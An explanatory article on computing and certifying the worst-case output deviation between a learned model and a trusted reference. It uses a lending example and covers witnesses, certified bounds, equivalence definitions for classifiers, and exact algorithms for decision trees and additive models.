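# Bounding the worst-case disagreement between a learned model and a trusted reference

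## The problem and the basic terms

The maximum deviation between two models is the largest difference between their outputs over a stated set of inputs. One of the two is a learned model, which a computer has fitted to data and which nobody yet has strong reason to trust. The other is a reference model, which people already rely on. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote the problem in one line:

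max over x in C of D(f(x), f0(x))

For example, a lender that has judged applicants for many years with a scorecard may now want to switch to a model learned from past loans. The scorecard is a short table of points for income, debts and payment history, which are added up to give a score. It is the reference model f0, and the new model is f. In this example, each model takes an application x and outputs a probability between 0 and 1 that the applicant will repay. The deviation measure D takes the two outputs and returns a number that is zero or larger. If D is the absolute difference, an applicant at 0.20 on the scorecard and 0.85 on the new model has a deviation of 0.65. The region C contains every application that the lender wants the comparison to cover, including combinations of entries that no past customer submitted. A careless choice of f0, C or D can make the resulting number worthless.

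A solution consists of the largest deviation and an input at which it occurs, and the input is often more useful. In a mortgage example built on US lending records, Wei and colleagues compared a newer model with a small decision tree, which served as the reference. The largest deviations in favour of approval all occurred among applicants with debt payments above 52% of income. The tree gave these applicants a low probability of approval, while the newer model put a large weight on their preapproval requests. A loan officer might well agree with the tree here. Elsewhere, the tree gave the same probability, 0.652, to a mixed group of applicants whom the newer model separated in ways that made sense, so the deviation there counts against the reference. A large maximum deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not establish which model is wrong.

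### Why average agreement does not settle it

Suppose the lender runs both models on 10,000 past applications and they reach the same decision on 9,990, an agreement rate of 99.9%. On the remaining ten, the scorecard gives 0.02 and the new model gives 0.97. The agreement rate would be the same if the models had given those ten applicants scores close to the cut-off, such as 0.49 and 0.51.

Averaging the size of the differences does not help much. If the models differ by 0.01 on the 9,990 applications and by 0.95 on the ten, the mean difference is about 0.011. Two models that differ by 0.011 on every application have almost the same mean difference, but their maximum difference is 0.011 instead of 0.95.

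A larger test set only partly helps. If the troublesome kind of application turns up once in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. That rate can also change once the model is in use, because the pool of applicants can change and people can learn which entries improve their results. Wei and colleagues chose the worst case for a related reason. Harmful outputs often arise where nothing in the data pointed to a problem, so they wanted a quantity that depends as little as possible on how likely each input is. They acknowledge that the maximum may be more pessimistic than necessary. Averages are still the better choice for a lender who wants to forecast next year's losses.

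### The types of model

How hard the maximum is to find depends mostly on how the two models work inside. Four types recur.

A **decision tree** routes an input through yes-or-no tests on single features to a leaf, which holds a fixed output. A **tree ensemble**, such as a random forest, adds or averages the outputs of many trees. An **additive model**, such as the lender's scorecard, computes a separate function of each feature and sums the results, sometimes passing the sum through an increasing function that turns it into a probability.

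A **neural network** consists of layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. The most common choice in this field is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values by zero and leaves the others alone. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden units, and its first output is y:

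h1 = ReLU(−2·x1 + x2 + 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 1)
y = 2·h1 − h2 + 2

Let this network be f0, and let f be a copy in which a programmer forgot the ReLU on the first unit, so that negative values pass through. Let the region be the square where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and let D be the absolute difference between their outputs. The two networks agree wherever −2·x1 + x2 + 1 is zero or more, which is three quarters of the square. They differ in the remaining corner. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for example, the original gives 0 and the faulty copy gives −2.

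### Four kinds of answer

The **exact maximum** for this pair is 2. It is easy to find with two inputs, but computing it for large models is often infeasible, so people settle for a weaker result.

A **certified upper bound** is a number proved to be at least as large as the maximum deviation. A crude proof bounds each network separately. On the square, the original's output stays between −2 and 5 and the faulty copy's between −4 and 5, so they can never differ by more than 9. This bound is valid but nearly useless. A better proof uses the fact that the second unit is identical in both networks and cancels. The remaining difference is twice the amount by which the first unit's sum falls below zero. That sum never falls below −1, which gives a tighter bound of 2.

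A **witness** is a concrete input at which the models differ by a known amount. At x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0 the two networks differ by 1.6, so their maximum difference is at least 1.6.

A witness and an upper bound together bracket the true maximum. With the crude proof, the maximum lies between 1.6 and 9. With the better proof and the witness at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both ends equal 2, so the maximum is exactly 2. A bracket can be useful even when its ends differ. Suppose the lender has a witness with a deviation of 0.31 and a certified bound of 0.40. The new model passes if the lender's policy tolerates deviations up to 0.5 and fails if the limit is 0.25. The lender needs more computation only if the limit falls between the two numbers, such as at 0.35. For tree ensembles, Wei and colleagues use a search that updates both numbers as it runs. They stopped it after two hours at most and took the best bracket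 it had reached.

A **statistical guarantee** limits, with a stated confidence, the fraction of the region where the deviation exceeds a given value. Suppose the lender draws 4,603 applications at random from the region and finds no deviation above 0.05. If the deviation exceeded 0.05 in 0.1% or more of the region, a sample with no such deviations would occur at most 1% of the time. The lender can therefore say with 99% confidence that the deviation exceeds 0.05 in less than 0.1% of the region. Here, 0.1% of the region means 0.1% of applications drawn the way the lender drew the sample. The guarantee does not limit how far apart the models can be where the deviation does exceed 0.05, so it cannot serve as the upper end of a bracket.

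### Sound and complete methods

Many tools check whether the deviation is below some number ε everywhere in the region. If it is, the two models are ε-equivalent. A tool that always gives a yes-or-no answer can also find the maximum deviation by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If both models output probabilities, the maximum lies between 0 and 1, and ten checks narrow it to an interval less than 0.001 wide.

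A method is sound if it never certifies a false bound, and complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe verifiers, the programs that check bounds, as returning true, false or unknown. Incomplete methods return unknown when their estimates are too loose. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provably valid explanations of neural networks, attributes this to over-approximation: the method encloses the true outputs in a wider set, which may break a limit that the true outputs respect. For example, the crude proof above gives a bound of 9, so the result would be "unknown" for whether the two small networks stay within 3 of each other, although they do.

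Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Never missing a true claim is just as easy. Szász and colleagues note that a plain search for counterexamples achieves this if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, but such a search will also certify false bounds.

In the field's annual competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation must produce a witness, the input that causes the violation, and the organizers run the network on it to check. This works because a witness can be checked by running both models on it once and comparing the outputs.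 A certified bound has no such quick test, so its users have to trust the proof or the program that produced it.

They also have to trust that the proof applies to the deployed network. Verifiers analyse networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 evaluates to 0 rather than 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of a machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly. Because these networks were designed to cause this failure, the result does not show that ordinary bounds are usually wrong. But a certified bound depends on an assumption about arithmetic that a witness from the deployed models does not need.

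### What the assessor can see

White-box access means the assessor knows the complete structure and parameters of both models. Query-only access means the assessor can only submit inputs and read outputs. A lender that buys its new model from a vendor may well have query-only access.

Queries can produce witnesses and statistical guarantees. Without further assumptions, they cannot produce an upper bound on the disagreement, because the models may behave in any way at the points the assessor has not tried. An upper bound becomes possible if the assessor knows a limit on how fast the outputs can change. Access to the internals of only one model may not be enough. Wei and colleagues found that when one model is simple and open and the other is a black box, their guarantee for the search is no better than with two black boxes. Engineers also cannot get an upper bound from queries alone when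 they test a new implementation of a large model by running it next to a trusted one. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) classes the outcome of such tests as empirical rather than formal evidence of equivalence.

### Where the problem comes from

Chip designers faced this question before machine learning researchers did. They rewrite circuits to make them smaller or faster, and then need to know that the new version still computes the same function. Brand (1993), in *Verification of large synthesized designs*, observed that existing techniques could do this for only a limited range of examples, and set out to extend the range. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, describe the standard construction. The designer feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins each pair of outputs with a gate that outputs 1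 exactly when the two differ. A solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, then looks for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. Such an input separates the designs; if the solver proves that none exists, the designs are equivalent. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to two values, and called the separating input a witness. The circuit method is still in use. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EquivFusion*, compared a small operation written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, with its hardware version. They proved the two equal for 8-bit outputs and found a separating input for 32-bit outputs.

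Most work on neural networks has studied one network at a time. Its standard problem is to check robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given image receives the same class as that image. Wei and colleagues point out that this is the maximum deviation problem where the region is that small neighbourhood and the reference f0 is constant on it. The general problem is at least as hard, since one can rewrite single-network verification as a question about the ε-equivalence of two networks (*Revisiting Differential Verification*, 2024). Even so, tools for single networks came first, as did the file formats they read. Eleftheriadis and colleagues planned to use such tools by composing the two networks in parallel into a single "product network". The competition's old format could not express a property that involved several networks, but its successor, VNN-LIB 2.0,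 can. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0 came out in 2026.

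## Choosing the reference, the region and the measure of disagreement

The choice of the reference model f0, the region C and the deviation measure D decides whether a bound has anything to do with safety. Suppose the lender has proved that its new model never deviates from the scorecard by more than 0.05. To conclude that the new model is safe to use, it needs four premises:

1. The scorecard behaves acceptably everywhere in the region.
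2. The region contains every application that the new model will receive.
3. A deviation of 0.05 or less, as D measures it, cannot turn acceptable behaviour into unacceptable behaviour.
4. The bound holds for the model that the lender actually runs.

The conclusion follows if all four are true. If any is false, the new model may still be safe, but the bound no longer gives the lender a reason to think so.

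A reference model can replace a written specification of the correct behaviour for every possible input. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), Ehlers considered it unrealistic to prove that a model conforms to such a specification, because no complete formal one exists. The paper instead used narrower "safety cases", such as robustness around example images of digits. A reference model covers more than these cases because it has an output for every input, but its mistakes become part of the specification.

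### Where a reference model comes from

Wei and colleagues list three sources of reference models. One is the models that a profession already uses, which may not involve machine learning, such as the FICO credit score in the United States and CHADS2, a points system for stroke risk. Thousands of practitioners have worked with such models for decades and know well how they behave. The models may still be inaccurate, and Wei and colleagues expect that a learned model may well improve on them.

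The reference can also be a model learned from data, once experts have read and approved it. Engineers in semiconductor manufacturing, for example, like decision trees because they can explain them to their superiors. They accept a tree only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it relies on make sense for the process. Experts can approve a model this way only if it is small enough to read.

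Finally, the reference can be a model with a long record of testing and use, or with a regulator's approval, even if nobody can interpret it. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US rules required a manufacturer that changed the learned model inside an approved medical device to either seek a new approval or show "substantial equivalence" to the approved version. A small maximum deviation from the approved model would be evidence of equivalence. An online retailer could likewise compare a retrained recommendation model with the version it has run for some time.

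A good record supports the safety argument less than it appears to, because it covers only inputs the reference has already encountered, mostly ordinary ones, and the argument requires the reference to behave acceptably across the whole region. A search for the largest deviation will often end at a strange input, where the record contains little or nothing about how the reference behaves.

In some applications, nobody can supply a trustworthy reference for the whole region. Wei and colleagues give the example of driving, where general rules are hard to write, but "stop or turn" is a simple and sensible rule if there is an obstacle ahead. An assessor can compare the learned model with that rule only in that situation, so the result supports no conclusion about other situations.

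### Objections to relying on the reference

The reference and the learned model may share an error. Suppose the lender's scorecard and new model were both built from past records that omitted a common type of debt. Both will overrate applicants with such debts, and the deviation between them may be zero. A proof that the deviation is small then guarantees that the new model repeats the scorecard's mistake.

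The bound seems meant to support only a relative claim, that the new model is at most slightly worse than one the lender already accepts. That is often enough for a regulator who has approved the old model. But the bound can't show that the new model is safe in any stronger sense than the one in which the reference was assumed to be acceptable.

Another reply is to use several references with different origins, which Wei and colleagues also suggest may help. *NoTB* (2026) applies a related idea to hardware designs written by language models, where there is no trusted design to compare against. For each specification, it collects designs from several model families, proves which are equivalent, and takes the largest equivalent group. It measures confidence in that group by the number of model families represented, so ten equivalent designs from one family count once. Specifications without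 enough support across families go to ordinary verification. Counting families is sensible because repeated samples from one model are likely to repeat its mistakes. But families that learned from similar data can also share mistakes, so even wide agreement is only evidence of correctness.

Conversely, a large deviation may be an improvement, as it was for some of the mortgage applicants in the previous section. This does not refute any premise, since the argument only infers safety from small deviations. But limiting deviation can conflict with the lender's reason for wanting a new model. The lender expects better decisions somewhere, and the new model's decisions can only be better where they differ from the scorecard's. If the lender chose the candidate with the lowest maximum deviation, it would favour whichever model copied the scorecard's errors most faithfully. Wei and colleagues therefore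 think it too simple to treat the maximum deviation as one more number to optimize when selecting a model.

Finally, Wei and colleagues warn that someone could choose the reference to hide a fault. A vendor could fit a small decision tree to the new model's own outputs and present the tree as the reference. The deviation would be small by construction and would have no bearing on safety. Less blatantly, the vendor could try twenty respectable references and report the one with the smallest deviation. Wei and colleagues recommend transparent documentation with guarantees of provenance, meaning a reliable record of where the reference came from. That would expose the copied tree. The assessor could also guard against selective reporting by fixing the reference, the region and the measure before anyone computes a deviation.

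### Choosing the region

The simplest region is the whole input space, which may be a reasonable choice for a table with a modest number of columns. A box is a more selective region that sets a minimum and maximum for each numerical feature and lists the allowed values for each categorical feature. For example, the lender might allow ages from 18 to 100 and loan amounts up to a million dollars.

For images, or tables with very many columns, most of the whole space consists of inputs that look like nothing in the world. Wei and colleagues suggest a union of balls around known data points x1, ..., xn in such cases:

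C = all x with ‖x − xi‖ ≤ r for at least one i

At r = 0, the region is the data set, and as r grows it expands towards the whole input space. The data don't have to be labelled. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature, each ball is a box in which every numerical feature can change by up to r at the same time.

Categories behave less smoothly because the usual encoding gives each one its own column of zeros and ones, which puts any two categories exactly 1 apart. A radius of 0.99 therefore keeps every category fixed, while a radius of 1.01 lets all of them change at once. Wei and colleagues saw the maximum deviation of some models jump at a radius of 1, so a lender that reports a radius should also report whether it is above or below 1.

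#### Do the balls cover enough?

*Revisiting Differential Verification* repeats an earlier criticism that balls around data points are not necessarily a meaningful specification. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that guarantees around chosen inputs give only partial assurance, since unsafe behaviour may occur elsewhere.

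Even thousands of small balls can leave almost all of the input space uncovered. With ten numerical features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 spans at most a fifth of the range in each feature, so it fills at most 0.2^10 of the space, or about one ten-millionth. Ten thousand such balls fill at most about 0.1% of the space.

Volume is a poor guide to how well the balls cover realistic inputs, because those inputs occupy a small part of the space and the balls are centred on the data. Still, the premise requires the region to contain every application that arrives, and a new applicant may easily differ from every earlier one by more than 0.1 in some feature. The lender can make the premise true by checking each application when it arrives and sending any that falls outside the region to a loan officer. With a box, the check takes a comparison or two per feature. With ten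 thousand balls, it takes a search for a near enough data point, which still requires little computation. If the balls are small, the lender may have to send many applications to the loan officer.

A larger region would reduce that workload, but it would also make the premise about the reference harder to defend, because the scorecard would have to behave acceptably on more inputs, including ones its designers didn't consider. The lender has to weigh one premise against the other itself, since no verification method can do this.

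#### Unlikely and impossible inputs

Wei and colleagues want the region to contain every input the model might receive, however improbable. A body temperature of 27°C is rare, but hypothermic patients exist, so a medical model's region should include it. The region can also extend beyond the training data. If a model learned from data on men and a hospital wants to use it for women, the region should include women.

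A box can contain impossible inputs because it restricts each column separately. For example, the Adult Income data, a standard set of census records, have one column for sex and another for family relationship. If a wife is by definition female and a husband male, then male wives and female husbands are impossible, but a box cannot exclude them. Wei and colleagues found some such combinations among the inputs that maximized deviation, although the features involved contributed much less than the leading ones.

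An upper bound remains valid, though perhaps too pessimistic, when the region includes impossible inputs, because the maximum over a larger region is at least as large as the maximum over any region it contains. Wei and colleagues rely on this when they let an assessor replace an awkwardly shaped region with the smallest box that contains it. But an impossible input can mislead when it is used as a witness. If the two models differ by 0.6 on a male wife, they may not differ by that much on any real person. Anyone who relies on a witness should therefore check that it is possible.

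When the rules are few and known, the assessor can split the region into boxes that satisfy them. Here, one box for female wives, one for male husbands and one for everybody else would exclude the impossible pairs. But each further rule can multiply the number of boxes, and many rules are hard to list. Wei and colleagues left the general treatment of such constraints to future work.

#### When one unlikely input decides the result

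The worst case ignores how likely each input is, so a single bizarre but possible application can determine the result. Wei and colleagues suggest that later versions of the problem could take likelihood into account, though these might offer a weaker guarantee. Computing the maximum separately for parts of the region, such as different age groups, is a partial remedy that keeps the worst-case approach. A maximum of 0.40 that occurs only among applicants over 95 calls for a different response from one that occurs in every group.

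### Choosing the deviation measure

For a model that approves or refuses loans, the most direct measure compares the decisions, but this gives D only two values, "same" and "different". Wei and colleagues therefore compare the scores that the models produce before applying a cut-off. When the outputs are single numbers, they say D should be zero if the outputs are equal and should never fall as one output moves further from the other. They add that symmetry may be desirable, so that swapping the models does not change D. A lender that loses far more from a bad loan than from a lost customer might reasonably reject symmetry and give more weight to deviations towards approval.

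The scale matters as well. Suppose one applicant's probability of repayment rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and another's from 0.949 to 0.999. Both probabilities rise by 0.05, but on the log-odds scale, which replaces a probability p by ln(p/(1 − p)), the first change is about 0.2 and the second about 4. The second applicant's chance of default falls from 5.1% to 0.1%, a factor of 51. If the lender sets interest rates according to the risk of default, log-odds are probably the better scale. If it only approves or refuses, with a cut-off of 0.52, only the first applicant's change affects the decision.

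When there are several outputs, D also has to combine their differences into one number. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give formulas for the sum of the absolute differences, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest absolute difference. If ten scores each differ by 0.3, the three measures are 3.0, about 0.95 and 0.3. Two networks can therefore be ε-equivalent at ε = 1 under the last two measures but not the first, so a claim of ε-equivalence is incomplete without the measure used.

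Some measures ignore most of the outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a network with a "circuit", a part of the network that is meant to account for its behaviour on a task. The comparison requires only that their scores for the correct class differ by no more than a set tolerance. This is a reasonable test of whether the circuit reproduces that score, but the two can still classify an input differently. If the network's scores for two classes are (5, 1) and the circuit's are (5, 6), their scores for the first class are identical, but the network chooses the first class and the circuit chooses the second. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification*, an earlier tool called NeuroDiff also checked a single output, although the standard definition of ε-equivalence covers all of them. Anyone comparing published bounds therefore has to check which outputs each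 bound covers.

If the new model can abstain and leave a case to a person, the measure of disagreement must also cover abstentions. Wei and colleagues assign each one a fixed, intermediate deviation. With a value of 0.2, for example, an abstention counts as worse than a small disagreement but better than a serious one. A model that always abstained would then have a maximum deviation of only 0.2, so the lender would also need to limit how often the model may abstain.

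### Four definitions of agreement between classifiers

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually produces one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores z1, ..., zn into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)i = e^zi / (e^z1 + ... + e^zn)

The network's confidence is the largest of these numbers. Four definitions of agreement are in use for such networks:

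- **ε-equivalence**: the scores of f and f0 differ by less than ε, under a stated measure, everywhere in the region.
- **Top-1 equivalence**: f and f0 choose the same class everywhere in the region.
- **δ-top-1 equivalence**: f and f0 choose the same class wherever in the region the confidence of f0 is at least δ. The threshold δ is at least 0.5.
- **Local implication**: in a neighbourhood of a given data point, f chooses the correct class wherever f0 does.

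*Revisiting Differential Verification* introduced δ-top-1 equivalence, and local implication comes from *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2025). The same pair of outputs can satisfy one definition and violate another. In the table below, there are two classes, the first class is correct, and the difference is the larger of the two score differences.

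| Scores of f0 | Scores of f | Difference | Within ε = 1? | Same class? | Allowed at δ = 0.9? | Allowed by implication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.02 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| (10, 0) | (1, 0) | 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 3) | (3, 0) | 3 | No | No | No | Yes |

In the top row, the scores are almost identical but lie on opposite sides of the class boundary. The confidence of f0 is only 0.505, so δ-top-1 equivalence at 0.9 does not constrain f. In the middle row, the scores are far apart, but both models predict the same class. In the bottom row, f0 is confidently wrong and f is right, an improvement that only local implication permits.

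Such conflicts also occur with real networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports that the verdicts on ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence differed in some of its tests on handwritten digits.

Top-1 equivalence is usually too strict a requirement for a classifier over a large region. Engineers often compare two networks because one is a pruned version of the other, with units or connections removed to make it smaller. Pruning inevitably changes some outputs, and near a boundary between classes a tiny change can alter the predicted class. *Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore describes top-1 equivalence as typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space. δ-top-1 equivalence avoids the problem by excluding inputs on which f0 has low confidence.

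#### How local implication works

Baninajjar and colleagues were concerned with medical devices such as wearable seizure detectors, which may need a compact version of a larger network. Users want the compact version to be right whenever the original is, and they welcome it when the compact version corrects the original's mistakes, so a one-way definition fits better than equivalence.

The method compares the margins of f and f0, where a network's margin over a rival class is its score for the correct class minus its score for the rival. For each rival, the method searches the neighbourhood for the input that minimises f's margin minus f0's margin. If this difference is never negative for any rival, f's margins are at least as large as f0's throughout the neighbourhood, so f is right wherever f0 is.

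The test is stricter than the definition. If f0 has a margin of 3 and f has a margin of 2, both networks are right but the test fails. Baninajjar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an alternative that tests only the implication, by minimizing the margin of f over the inputs where the margin of f0 is positive.

This distinction affects how to read their comparison of two digit classifiers, which had been through different strengths of training against adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause errors). For 42% of the test images, they could prove that the more strongly trained network was right whenever the other was, and for 20% they could prove the reverse. But separate checks had already certified both networks as correct throughout the same small neighbourhood of every image, so each was right whenever the other was in all cases. The two percentages show how often one network's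 margin provably never fell below the other's, which is useful to know but is not a difference in correctness.

Local implication also requires the correct class. Near a labelled image, it is reasonable to assume that the label still applies. There are no labels to use across a whole input space, so the definition is local.

### How confidence limits a change of class

ε-equivalence and δ-top-1 equivalence are connected, because high confidence forces a gap between the scores. The proof in *Revisiting Differential Verification* takes a few lines. Suppose f0 has scores z1, ..., zn at some input and gives class i a confidence of at least δ:

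e^zi ≥ δ · (e^z1 + ... + e^zn)

Moving the term for class i to the left gives

(1 − δ) · e^zi ≥ δ · (sum of e^zj over all other classes j)

Every term in the sum is positive, so the left side is also at least as large as δ · e^zj for each single rival j. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

zi − zj ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At δ = 0.9, the right side is ln 9, or about 2.197. So wherever the reference is at least 90% confident, its chosen class leads every other class by at least 2.197.

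If each score of f differs from the corresponding score of f0 by less than ε, the leading score can fall by less than ε and a rival's can rise by less than ε, so the lead shrinks by less than 2ε. Differences below 1.098, half the lead of 2.197, therefore cannot change the class. This limit rises to about 2.297 at δ = 0.99 and drops to zero at δ = 0.5.

The calculation also works in reverse. If an assessor has proved that all scores differ by less than 1, the classes must agree wherever the reference's confidence is at least 0.881. A proof of ε-equivalence therefore also guarantees that the classes agree at high confidence, without further computation. For models that report probabilities instead of scores, if one class has a probability of at least 0.9, every other class has at most 0.1, so differences below 0.4 cannot change the choice.

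Two outputs can differ by more than the limit and still give the same class, as (10, 0) and (1, 0) do. A gap of 2.197 (ln 9) is equivalent to 90% confidence when there are two classes, but not when there are more. With ten classes, a class that leads each of the other nine by exactly ln 9 has a confidence of 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. *Revisiting Differential Verification* uses the gap instead of the confidence condition because it is easier for a solver to handle. The solver therefore checks some inputs that it could have skipped. Any proof it finds is still valid, but a counterexample may fall below the confidence threshold, so the program has to check its confidence.

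### The cost of relying on the reference's confidence

δ-top-1 equivalence places no limit on what f does where f0 is unsure. If the lender adopts it with δ = 0.9, the new model may do anything at all with applicants on whom the reference is 89% confident. This is tolerable only if the lender has some other safeguard for them.

The guarantee is empty if the reference never reaches a confidence of δ in the region, because δ-top-1 equivalence then holds whatever the new model does. A very high threshold can make it nearly empty. *Revisiting Differential Verification* describes a proof at δ = 1 − 10^−7 as an extremely limited guarantee, since by the formula above the reference's chosen class has to lead every other by at least 16.1. A statement that two models are δ-top-1 equivalent is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The assessor should also report how much of the region, or at least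 what share of real inputs, reaches the threshold.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* defends the reliance on confidence by arguing that people already trust the reference, including its confidence. This is only partly convincing, because an organization may have used a classifier for years and looked only at the classes it predicted. That record supports the predictions but not the confidence values. The paper also mentions calibration, which adjusts a network so that, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration helps, but it only describes averages over data, while the safety argument concerns every input in the region, including rare ones on which a well-calibrated network may still be confidently wrong.

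Another choice is whether a disagreement counts when only one classification is confident, or only when both are. Athavale and colleagues study a single network that receives two slightly different inputs, but the same question arises with two models and one input. Their asymmetric definition requires that a confident classification not change, even if the network has low confidence on the second input. They found that this can be too restrictive and may fail even for networks that seem secure. Their symmetric definition requires agreement only when both classifications are confident.

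In the lender example, the symmetric version would allow a new model to refuse an applicant with 60% confidence when the reference approves with 95%. Athavale and colleagues consider this version meaningful where people inspect low-confidence predictions or defer the decision. But if the lender acts automatically on the 60% refusal, the guarantee does not cover the kind of disagreement that the comparison was supposed to find.

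### Whether the bound applies to the deployed model

The program the lender runs can differ from the mathematical function covered by a proof, partly because of rounding. *Revisiting Differential Verification* acknowledged in 2024 that none of the available tools for checking equivalence came with a principled argument that their results survive rounding. Some tools widen their intervals slightly, which covers rounding in the verifier but not in the deployed network. Adding an allowance to the certified bound should cover ordinary rounding errors, provided that the lender has some estimate of their size. It would not cover networks built to exploit the machine's arithmetic, like those in the previous section.

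Engineers also rewrite models for speed, or move them to different hardware, after an assessor has analysed them. The new program is implementation-equivalent to the original if it still computes the same function. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* approaches this problem by putting the operations of both programs into a joint graph, then using rewrite rules to group those that compute the same thing. If such a check succeeds, the lender has a reason to apply the bound to the new program.

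A lender that buys its model as an online service faces a more basic problem, because the vendor could run a different model from the one the assessor analysed. Comparing a few outputs may not reveal the switch. Without a better check, the lender has only the vendor's word that the certified bound applies to the model used for its loan decisions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) develops a protocol for checking that a provider ran the agreed model. The protocol is based on paths through the network and grew out of earlier research on comparing the internal representations of neural networks.

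## Exact answers for decision trees and additive models

Wei and colleagues worked out how to compute the exact maximum deviation for decision trees and additive models, even over infinitely many inputs, with a modest amount of arithmetic. For tree ensembles, the computation may only give lower and upper bounds on the maximum.

### Comparing two trees

Suppose the lender's reference is a tree with one test. It gives a repayment probability of 0.9 if an applicant's debt payments are at most 50% of income, and 0.2 otherwise. The learned model is also a tree with one test. It gives 0.3 if the applicant earns at most $40,000 a year, and 0.7 otherwise. Every applicant falls into one of four combinations of leaves, and both outputs are constant within each combination. The table shows the deviations.

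| | Reference 0.9 (debt ratio at most 50%) | Reference 0.2 (debt ratio above 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 0.3 (income at most $40,000) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model 0.7 (income above $40,000) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The maximum deviation is 0.6, and any applicant in the top left cell is a witness.

The same method works for larger trees. Each test on the way to a leaf limits one feature, so the leaf is a box. Two leaves overlap if their ranges overlap in every feature, and the overlap is again a box. If leaf l of the learned tree gives the output yl, and leaf m of the reference gives y0m, then

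max over x in C of D(f(x), f0(x)) = max over overlapping pairs (l, m) of D(yl, y0m)

A pair counts only if part of its overlap lies in the region C. Trees with L and L0 leaves have at most L × L0 such pairs, so two trees with 1,000 leaves each need at most a million comparisons. The method assumes each test uses a single feature, because a test such as "income minus debt exceeds $10,000" produces a leaf with a slanted edge rather than a box.

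Shrinking the region removes pairs. If the lender accepts applications only from people who earn more than $40,000, the top row of the table disappears and the maximum falls to 0.5. If it also excludes debt ratios above 50%, only the deviation of 0.2 remains.

When a region is made of balls, a slight increase in radius can bring in a new pair of leaves. Suppose the data contain one applicant, with a debt ratio of 45% and an income of $42,000, and the deviation at that point is 0.2. If the region also includes changes of up to three percentage points in the ratio and $3,000 in income, it contains incomes below $40,000, and the maximum deviation rises to 0.6.

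If D only records whether two classes are the same or different, checking the pairs of paths is enough to decide whether two trees always agree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, proposed this to replace a method that first reduces each tree to a shortest logical formula. On trees they designed to be hard for the older method, the reduction had not finished after 150,000 seconds (almost 42 hours) for a tree with 45 nodes. Comparing paths took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes and 469 seconds for trees with 6,003. The larger trees had five times as many nodes and took about 127 times as long, which fits their worst-case estimate of cubic growth for trees of equal size. They note that an unpublished 1998 report already contained a fast algorithm for trees with two classes.

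### Comparing an additive model with a tree

An additive model has the form

f(x) = g⁻¹(f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd))

Each fj is a function of one feature, and the link function g maps the model's output to the sum. If the output is a probability and the sum s is its log-odds, then g⁻¹(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s).

Within one leaf of the reference tree, f0 has a constant value y0. The largest deviation in that leaf must therefore occur where f is either highest or lowest. The highest value of f comes from the highest sum. Because the features can vary independently inside a box, the highest sum is simply the sum of each term's highest value:

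max of (f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd)) = max of f1(x1) + ... + max of fd(xd)

The same is true of the minimum. The computer finds both extremes in every leaf of the reference and keeps the largest deviation.

For example, in the leaf where the reference gives 0.9, suppose the new model adds a debt term that runs from −1 to 1, an income term from −2 to 1 and a payment history term from −1.5 to 1. The sum then runs from −4.5 to 3, and the probability from 0.011 to 0.953. The deviation is 0.889 at the low end and 0.053 at the high end, so the maximum in this leaf is 0.889.

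The computation grows linearly with the number of features. If 20 features have ten possible values each, the method evaluates 200 terms per leaf instead of all 10^20 combinations, and each additional feature of this kind adds ten terms per leaf.

#### The assumptions

The argument requires that D never falls as one output moves further from the other. It also requires an increasing link function, so that a higher sum always means a higher output. The identity, logarithm and log-odds functions all qualify.

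The region must be a box, or a union of boxes that the computer can process one at a time. Otherwise, the best value for one feature may be incompatible with the best value for another. For linear models, the region can be any convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), because standard solvers handle the resulting problem efficiently.

If the reference is also additive, like the lender's scorecard, the computer can subtract one model from the other feature by feature and treat the difference as a single additive model. Here Wei and colleagues require D to depend only on the difference between the two sums, so models that predict probabilities must be compared in log-odds.

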